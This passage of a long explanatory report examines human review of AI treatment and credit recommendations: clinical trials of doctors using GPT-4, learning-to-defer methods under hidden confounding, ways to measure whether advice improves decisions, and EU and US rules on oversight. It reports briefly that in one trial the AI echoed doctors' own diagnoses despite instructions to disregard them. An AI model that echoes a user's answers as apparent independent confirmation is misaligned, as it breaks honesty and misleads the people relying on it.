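Nobody in the experiment reviewed a causal analysis, but the earlier drug table suggests why the same ranking might hold for such analyses. A what-if question would reveal that the sign reverses without the adjustment for severity, but not which sign is right. A question about assumptions could lead someone to ask when nurses recorded severity, and the answer would settle which sign is right. However, reviewers may list only the assumptions they can see in the plan. Less over-reliance means a higher c, but a forcing question that makes people doubt sound advice would also raise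 o.

### Whether the doctor or the AI goes first

Doctors who commit to an answer before seeing the AI's should be better protected from being swayed by bad advice. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tested whether the order matters with 70 US doctors and a customized version of GPT-4. In one group, the AI gave its diagnoses before the doctor answered. In the other, doctors answered first, pasted their answers and the case into the chat, and could then revise their answers. In both groups, the system could also produce a table comparing the doctor's answers with its own and criticizing each diagnosis.

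| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors using conventional resources | 75% |
| Doctor first, then AI | 82% |
| AI first, then doctor | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The 3-point difference between the two orders was not statistically significant, and the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to the patient, doctors who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 points higher (95% interval 1.1 to 16).

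The best order probably depends on how often the AI's advice is wrong. In the trial, the AI alone had the highest average score, so a doctor who copied it would have done well. The trial therefore does not establish that the AI should go first. In the earlier study of skin conditions, experienced doctors did worse when they saw a wrong suggestion before forming their own opinion.

The 75% baseline also came from the first answers of the doctors who later saw the AI's opinion, so some of their improvement to 82% could reflect a second look at the case. After they saw the AI's answer, their scores on diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

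When the doctor answered first, the AI tended to repeat the doctor's answers, even though it had been instructed to disregard them. Everett and colleagues checked 29 cases from each group. The AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it had seen them, compared with 3% when it answered first. A doctor who takes this agreement as independent confirmation will become more confident for no good reason.

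A simple way to avoid both problems is to have the AI analyse the case without seeing the doctor's answer, and have the software hide the result until the doctor has committed to an answer. The trial didn't test this. For a causal analysis, the doctor could write down how colleagues decide who gets the drug before seeing the agent's list of confounders. This could expose omissions, which the marketing professionals in the earlier study struggled to notice.

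### Sending the unsafe cases to a person

Reviewers do better when they check only the doubtful cases. Suppose software flags 200 of the 1,000 recommendations in the opening example, and these contain 80 of the 100 errors. The reviewer corrects 40 of the 80 errors and wrongly overrides 6 of the 120 correct recommendations. The final error rate is 6.6%, compared with 9.5% when the reviewer checks all 1,000.

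Software can learn from its past mistakes which diagnoses to flag, but it can't do this for causal recommendations because no record shows which ones were mistaken. Some algorithms instead calculate how wrong an estimate could be and defer to a person when the possible error is too large. They use records of patients' features, treatments and outcomes, plus a number, Λ (lambda), that someone has to choose. Λ is the largest factor by which an unrecorded trait is assumed to raise or lower a patient's odds of getting the treatment.

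For example, 400 of the 500 severe patients in the drug table took the drug, and 30% of them died, while 40% of the 100 untreated patients died. With Λ = 1.5, the untreated patients' death rate had they taken the drug could have been between 30%/1.5 = 20% and 30% × 1.5 = 45%. If all 500 had taken the drug, the overall death rate would have been between 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 20% = 28% and 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 45% = 33%. The same steps give the range if none of them had taken it.

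| Λ | Chance that a severe patient gets the drug | Deaths if all take it | Deaths if none do | Effect on deaths, in points | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 30% | 40% | −10 | Recommend the drug |
| 1.2 | 77% to 83% | 29.0% to 31.2% | 34.7% to 46.4% | −17.4 to −3.5 | Recommend the drug |
| 1.5 | 73% to 86% | 28.0% to 33.0% | 29.3% to 56.0% | −28.0 to +3.7 | Defer to the doctor |

The last column applies the simplest rule, from *Quantifying Ignorance in Individual-Level Causal-Effect Estimates under Hidden Confounding* (2021), which withholds a recommendation when the range of possible effects includes zero. For these patients, the range first includes zero at Λ = 1.33, so even a modest hidden influence on prescribing is enough to refer all of them to the doctor.

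That rule does not account for how good the doctor is. *When to Act and When to Ask* (Ghoummaid and Shalit, 2024) proposes CARED, a method meant to account for this. It gives each option a penalty and trains a model to choose the option with the lowest one. The penalty for treating is the best plausible outcome without treatment minus the worst plausible outcome with it. The penalty for not treating is the best plausible outcome with treatment minus the worst plausible outcome without it. The penalty for deferring to the doctor is based on comparing the outcomes doctors achieved with the plausible outcomes of the opposite choice.

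With Λ = 1.2, treating the severe patients gains 3.5 points of survival and not treating them loses 17.4. The gain from deferring depends on which version of the method the hospital uses. The conservative version assumes the worst about the choice the doctor didn't make, which gives an average gain of 11.4 points, so it defers. The optimistic version assumes the best, which gives 1.5 points, so it recommends the drug. Ghoummaid and Shalit let the user choose the version. Deferring could be right even though the drug helps severe patients on average, because the doctor may know which of them it would harm.

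They prove that doctor and model together do better than either alone, under certain assumptions about the estimated ranges. In particular, Λ must be large enough to cover the real confounding, and the data can't show whether it is. Users can also tune Λ to get the share of deferrals they want, but a hospital that lowers it because its doctors are busy may make it too small for the guarantee to hold.

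CARED calculates the penalty for deferring to the doctor from each patient's actual outcome, so a patient who survived by luck makes the doctor's decision look better than it was. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) criticize this sensitivity to chance in *A Causal Target for Learning to Defer Under Hidden Confounding*. Their method bases the probability of deferring on how much the outcome ranges with and without treatment overlap. They prove that good performance on the method's training objective limits how far the resulting policy can fall short of the best one.

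Treatment often involves a series of choices, as in the sepsis example. *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty* (2021) compares deferring now with waiting one more step, so the software can hand over a patient before the situation becomes dangerous. Domain experts also have to set a parameter here that balances the risks against the demands on their own time.

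Tests on real decisions are missing. Ghoummaid and Shalit, like Li and colleagues, used synthetic and semi-synthetic data. Both groups assume that when the software defers, the doctor does what the records show. But a doctor who receives only the hard cases, with a message that the software couldn't decide, may act differently. In the *B-Learner* (2023) experiment, the researchers knew the best treatment for each person only because they had simulated the outcome both with and without treatment. The experiment's error rate counts wrong recommendations among the cases the software kept, but not the expert's mistakes on deferred cases.

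The method makes most sense when the person has information that is missing from the file, like the loan officers who learned about applicants' jobs in conversation. The cardiologists who prescribed encainide had no such information, and deferring to them would have continued the harm.

### Measuring whether the advice improves decisions

Accurate advice does not help if people follow it only when it is wrong, so Kosuke Imai and colleagues developed a method that evaluates the human decision. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) describes an experiment in which the decision-maker sees the AI's recommendation in randomly chosen cases. A person makes every final decision, so the method can be used even where the law forbids leaving a decision to a machine.

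Random assignment is useful in lending because a lender can't tell how many of the applicants it rejected would have repaid. Suppose loan officers decide on 1,000 randomly assigned applications with AI advice and another 1,000 without it.

| | Without advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|
| Approved and repaid | 540 | 570 |
| Approved and defaulted | 60 | 50 |
| Rejected, outcome unknown | 400 | 380 |

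Because chance decided which applications came with advice, both groups should contain about the same number of people who would default. If officers with advice approved 10 fewer of them, they must have rejected 10 more. Likewise, they approved 30 more people who repaid, so they rejected 30 fewer who would have repaid. The advice therefore produced 40 more correct decisions per 1,000, or 4 percentage points, although nobody knows how many of the rejected applicants would have defaulted. This calculation works only if the advice affects repayment solely through the officer's decision. The comparison would also be less accurate if officers applied what they learned from the advice to their other cases.

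The experiment doesn't include decisions made by the AI alone. If the officer rejected someone the AI would have approved, the outcome of approval is unknown. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* therefore gives only a range for how the AI alone would compare with the human.

A hospital can test treatment advice by randomly choosing which patients' doctors see it, then comparing deaths between the two groups. If fewer patients die when doctors see the advice, it helped, even if nobody can tell which patients it saved. The trial would need about 13,500 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in deaths from 10% to 9%.

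An average benefit can hide cases where advice makes decisions worse. Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I stay or should I show?*, estimate this for each kind of case:

value of showing the advice = error rate without it − error rate with it.

One method uses software that shows a person the AI's advice only when the expected benefit is large enough to justify showing it. Training the software requires cases that different people have judged with and without the advice. In two user studies, people did as well or better when the software decided when to show advice as when they chose for themselves. But participants seemed less willing to follow advice that appeared automatically than advice they had requested, which may have limited the benefit. Training also requires known correct answers, such as whether an email is fraudulent, and a hospital has no such answer for how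 a treatment affects an individual patient.

### Time, fatigue and missing feedback

In the trial by Everett and colleagues, a case took an average of 631 seconds when the AI answered first and 688 when the doctor did, a difference that could be due to chance. If each check in the opening example took ten minutes, 1,000 checks would take 167 hours and remove five errors, or about 33 hours per error. Checking only the 200 flagged recommendations would take about one hour per error. The last figure assumes that the flags catch most of the errors, which nobody has shown deferral algorithms can do for real causal claims.

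Fatigue could cancel the benefit of review. If the tired reviewer corrects 40% of the wrong recommendations instead of 50%, the final error rate is 10.5%, and the hospital would do better with no review. *Trust or Verify?*, the protocol for the 2025 trial of flawed ChatGPT advice, raises the concern that growing mental demands could gradually affect doctors' decisions. But a 75-minute session with six cases can't show what happens at the end of a long shift. Forcing questions probably add to the strain if they appear with every recommendation, so it may be better to save them for decisions that are hard to reverse.

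The hardest problem is that reviewers of causal claims rarely find out whether they were right. If a doctor overrides the software and withholds a drug, and the patient recovers, the patient might have recovered with the drug too. The doctor therefore can't tell whether the override was right, and the hospital can't use the case to calculate c or o. The hospital could instead estimate them by mixing test recommendations into reviewers' normal workload, without risk to patients. The test recommendations would cover questions that randomized trials have already answered. Reviewers who know the trials would recognize some of the tests, so the estimates would probably be too favourable.

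## What law and supervisors require of human reviewers

A hospital or bank can measure how many of the software's wrong recommendations its reviewers correct, but the main EU and US rules on such software don't require it to. The rules also rarely require evidence that a causal claim is valid, as opposed to evidence that a prediction is accurate. The table shows the rules as of October 2026.

| Rule | Status | Evidence that a causal claim is valid | Evidence that reviewers catch errors |
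|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, human oversight | Adopted, but applies only from December 2027 or August 2028 | Not required | Not required |
| FDA guidance on decision-support software | Revised in January 2026, not binding | Partly, in one example | Usability tests "in some cases" |
| US model-risk guidance for banks | Replaced in April 2026, not binding | Review of assumptions, but not for generative AI | Not required |
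| US duty to give reasons for refusing credit | Binding | Not required | Not required |

### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Those listed in Annex III include software that assesses individuals' creditworthiness (except to detect fraud), software that assesses risk or sets prices for individuals' life and health insurance, and software for emergency patient triage. Other medical AI is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and an outside body must assess the device before sale. EU device law requires such an assessment for most software that informs treatment decisions.

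Many causal claims fall outside these categories. A model of company bankruptcy doesn't assess an individual, and factor investing isn't on the list. If an agent analyses old hospital records for a research paper, the Act's rules for high-risk products won't normally apply, even if doctors later change how they treat patients because of the paper.

The official text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires the systems it covers to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Reviewers must be able to understand the system's limitations, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. The developer must also enable them "to remain aware" of automation bias.

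Awareness may not be enough to stop reviewers from following bad advice. In the trial described earlier, training didn't fully protect doctors from flawed ChatGPT advice. Article 14 also sets no minimum for errors caught and no maximum for correct advice overridden, so the reviewer in the previous section who raised the error rate from 5% to 7.25% could satisfy it.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act divides responsibility unevenly between the companies that provide AI systems and the organisations that use them. For example, a software company can put a warning on the screen, but the bank decides how many cases a loan officer must review in an hour. The Act does separately require organisations that use high-risk systems to choose reviewers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

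Article 14 sets a more specific rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. At least two competent people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Even this rule does not require measuring how often the reviewers are wrong.

Article 14 doesn't distinguish causal claims from predictions, and Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy. The developer of the pneumonia model could truthfully have reported high accuracy even though the model rated asthma as protective. A regulator might still object, but only if someone noticed the causal error, because the Act also requires developers to identify foreseeable risks to health, and sending asthmatic patients home is such a risk.

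None of these duties applies yet. According to the National Law Review, an amendment known as the AI Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026 and moved the start date for Annex III uses, including credit assessment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. *Digital Omnibus AI*, by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, gives 2 August 2028 as the new date for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems on the market before their date generally have to comply only if their design later changes significantly. A bank that installs a credit model in early 2027 and leaves it unchanged may therefore never have to meet Article 14.

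### When the FDA leaves the checking to the doctor

In the United States, a doctor's ability to check a recommendation helps determine whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the software at all. Under a 2016 law, decision-support software is *not* a medical device if it meets four criteria:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart trace.
2. It works from medical information, such as patient records and clinical guidelines.
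3. It supports a health professional's decision about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software.

Software that advises patients directly doesn't qualify for this exemption.

The FDA's current interpretation is *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January. It replaced a version published on 6 January, which had revised the 2022 guidance. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) report in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the FDA issued the 6 January version without seeking public comment, and that its commissioner presented the change as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation".

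The FDA normally expects exempt software to offer options. But it doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. This is reasonable when a guideline establishes that only one option is appropriate, but riskier when that conclusion comes from the software's own causal analysis. In the earlier drug example, the crude comparison would make withholding the drug look like the only sensible choice.

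Software for urgent decisions fails the fourth criterion because doctors are unlikely to have time to review its reasoning. A tool that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble can therefore be exempt from device rules, but one that predicts the risk over the next 24 hours can't. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the FDA still hasn't defined "time critical". The AI Clinician, which recommended drug doses for patients in intensive care, would almost certainly count as a device. The pneumonia model is harder to classify because a doctor may have minutes or hours to decide whether to admit someone.

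The FDA recommends that developers seeking to meet the fourth criterion describe the data, the method and the validation results in plain language. The software should also alert the doctor to missing or unexpected values, such as an empty frailty field for one patient. This alert won't appear if the hospital never recorded frailty for anyone, because the software has no frailty field to check.

In one of its examples, the FDA comes close to requiring causal evidence. The software ranks approved cancer drugs using the results of clinical studies, and shows the doctor how large each study was, whether it was randomized and what the comparison group received. A doctor could use these details to judge whether a drug caused the better outcomes. A developer who trains software on a hospital's own records has no such studies to show, and might report only how accurate the software was on past patients.

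In its guidance, the FDA describes automation bias and acknowledges that urgency makes it worse. It seems to assume that a doctor with enough time and a clear explanation will rely on their own judgment. Earlier experiments give reason to doubt this, since explanations of wrong advice made medical students less accurate. The FDA says developers may "in some cases" need usability testing. These tests could include wrong recommendations and count how many the doctors correct, but the FDA doesn't ask for this.

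Software can therefore avoid FDA review partly because a doctor is supposed to review it, even if no one has measured how well doctors do so. Classifying more software as devices wouldn't completely solve the problem, because many devices reach the US market after their manufacturers show substantial equivalence to an existing device, often without a trial of their effect on patients.

### AI as evidence about a drug

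In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance for drug companies that use AI to produce evidence for regulatory decisions. It sets out seven steps for judging whether a model is *credible*, meaning trustworthy for a particular use. The company defines the question and the model's role in answering it, assesses the risk, plans and carries out tests, documents the results, and decides whether the model is good enough. The risk depends on how much the decision relies on the model and how serious a wrong decision would be.

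In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, and a model decides which trial participants can go home after a dose instead of staying under observation. Both parts of the risk are high, so the FDA would expect strong evidence. But the right evidence depends on what the model predicts. Suppose it learned from earlier trials in which staff observed everyone. Observation probably had little effect on who had the reaction, but it may have prevented some deaths. A model that predicts death could therefore make the same mistake as the pneumonia model, by rating patients as safe who survived only because a nurse was watching them.

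A company that follows the steps carefully should notice this difference, because it has to define the question before choosing the tests. But the method doesn't guarantee that it will, and accuracy on the earlier trials wouldn't reveal the error. If a doctor also examined each participant, the decision would depend less on the model, and the model's assessed risk could fall. Lowering it would be a mistake if nobody had checked whether the doctor can spot the patients the model gets wrong.

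US law is much stricter about the drug itself. To get approval, a company must provide substantial evidence from "adequate and well-controlled" investigations that the drug works. This requirement for causal evidence doesn't extend to software that later recommends the approved drug to a particular patient.

### What bank supervisors expect

SR 11-7 was the main US guidance on banks' use of models from 2011 until 17 April 2026, when the country's three main federal bank regulators replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The OCC, which regulates national banks, also withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models, according to its bulletin announcing the change, *Model Risk Management* (2026).

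The new text is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It isn't enforceable, and supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. The text doesn't cover investment funds that aren't part of a bank.

One of the two parts of the recommended validation that matter most for causal claims is a review of *conceptual soundness*, which examines the model's design, including its assumptions, data and qualitative judgments. During this review, a validator could ask why some customers got higher credit limits than others. But the guidance accepts that for some models it may be more practical to compare the results with those of another model. That comparison wouldn't help if both models had learned from the same confounded records.

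*Outcomes analysis* compares the model's output with what happened. In the earlier credit-limit example, 7.2% of customers with high limits defaulted. A model that predicts 7.2% will pass this test as long as underwriters keep giving high limits mainly to safe customers. It will fail only after the bank raises everyone's limit and 12% default.

The guidance warns that even an accurate model can be risky if a bank misuses it, and it recommends further analysis before a bank uses a model for a new purpose. Using a default forecast to set credit limits is clearly a new purpose. A good validator could therefore use the guidance to demand causal evidence, but a validator could also follow it without raising the subject.

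The guidance also recommends "effective challenge", which means critical review by objective experts who have enough independence and influence to get a model changed. These qualifications are sensible, but they don't show how many faulty models a reviewer would catch, and the guidance doesn't suggest testing reviewers with deliberately planted faults.

The largest gap in the guidance is its exclusion of generative and agentic AI. It excludes them because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", and leaves banks to choose suitable controls. If an agent decides which confounders to adjust for and then runs an ordinary regression, the regression probably counts as a model under the guidance, but the agent doesn't. A bank could then validate the regression carefully and overlook the choice of confounders, which is the part most likely to be wrong. The OCC reports that the regulators plan to ask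 for information about banks' use of AI, including these systems. The national association of state regulators released a resource in September to help examiners assess AI, according to the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor.

### Reasons that match the score

Lenders have a firmer duty towards applicants they refuse. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender to give specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored, but the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. It must disclose a factor such as the age of the applicant's car even if the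 connection to creditworthiness is unclear.

The duty therefore concerns how the lender decided, not what causes default. The lender can give as reasons the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below people who barely passed, or those on which the applicant fell furthest below applicants overall. These two methods can produce different reasons.

| | Applicant's points | Average of those who barely passed | Average of all applicants |
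|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | 10 | 20 | 15 |
| Years in current job | 12 | 18 | 22 |

Compared with people who barely passed, she is 10 points behind on savings and 6 on her job, so savings is the main reason. Compared with all applicants, she is 5 points behind on savings and 10 on her job, so her job is the main reason. Both methods are acceptable, even though they give different main reasons for the same applicant and model. As the earlier example of borrowed savings showed, she can't learn from either reason what would make her more likely to repay.

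The status of the CFPB's guidance on AI is less clear. In a 2023 circular, it warned that lenders using AI or complex models often couldn't rely on its sample list of reasons, according to *CFPB Calls for Increased Specificity and Accuracy on Reasons for Credit Denials* (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, 2023). It withdrew this circular and a related one from 2022 on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page. *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (Liput, 2026), a column in the mortgage trade press, reports that the CFPB issued a new circular on 5 May 2026, saying that lenders using complex algorithms must still give specific, accurate reasons for a refusal. The number Liput gives, 2026-03, is close to that of the withdrawn circular 2022-03, which covered the same subject, so he may have confused the two. The underlying duty to give reasons applies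 whether or not there is a new circular. Regulation B itself changed in April 2026, but the changes listed in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, by the advocacy group National Consumer Law Center, concern discrimination and access to credit, not the reasons for refusal.

### For and against relying on a reviewer

One good reason to keep a person in charge of these decisions is accountability, since a doctor, unlike a program, can lose a licence for ignoring an obvious danger. Another is that people contribute knowledge of context that would otherwise be lost. Loan officers knew about applicants' jobs from conversations, and the pneumonia researchers recognised that the asthma rule made no medical sense.

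People also need someone who can hear their objections. Congress expanded the duty to give reasons in 1976. *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, published in Consumer Compliance Outlook, quotes legislative history that describes how applicants would benefit from learning, for example, that a recent change of job had counted against them. An applicant who hasn't changed jobs can then point out the mistake. EU data-protection law goes further for some fully automated decisions and gives people the right to obtain human intervention and contest the result. These rights work well for correcting a wrong fact about one person but offer little protection against a confounder, because an applicant can't see how the lender treated thousands of others.

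The argument against relying on human reviewers is that they can't use their power to correct an error if they don't notice it. In *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, one practitioner complains that too many people treat human oversight as a "panacea" and stop worrying about the AI. Relying on reviewers can also lead to unfair blame. If a hospital's software omits a confounder and a doctor approves its advice after two minutes, the doctor may be blamed for an error that the developer was better placed to prevent.

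In a 2022 paper, Ben Green, who also ran the lending experiments described earlier, examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. He concluded that people often can't perform the oversight expected of them, and that such policies can make faulty algorithms seem acceptable. He proposed that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using it and show that the planned oversight works.

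His proposal concerns government, but a medical or banking regulator could adopt the same principle. It could require a hospital to mix test recommendations into its reviewers' work, as the previous section suggested, and report the results. Those results wouldn't show that the software's other causal claims are valid. The regulator would need to ask for separate evidence for those claims, starting with how doctors or lenders made the decisions recorded in the data.
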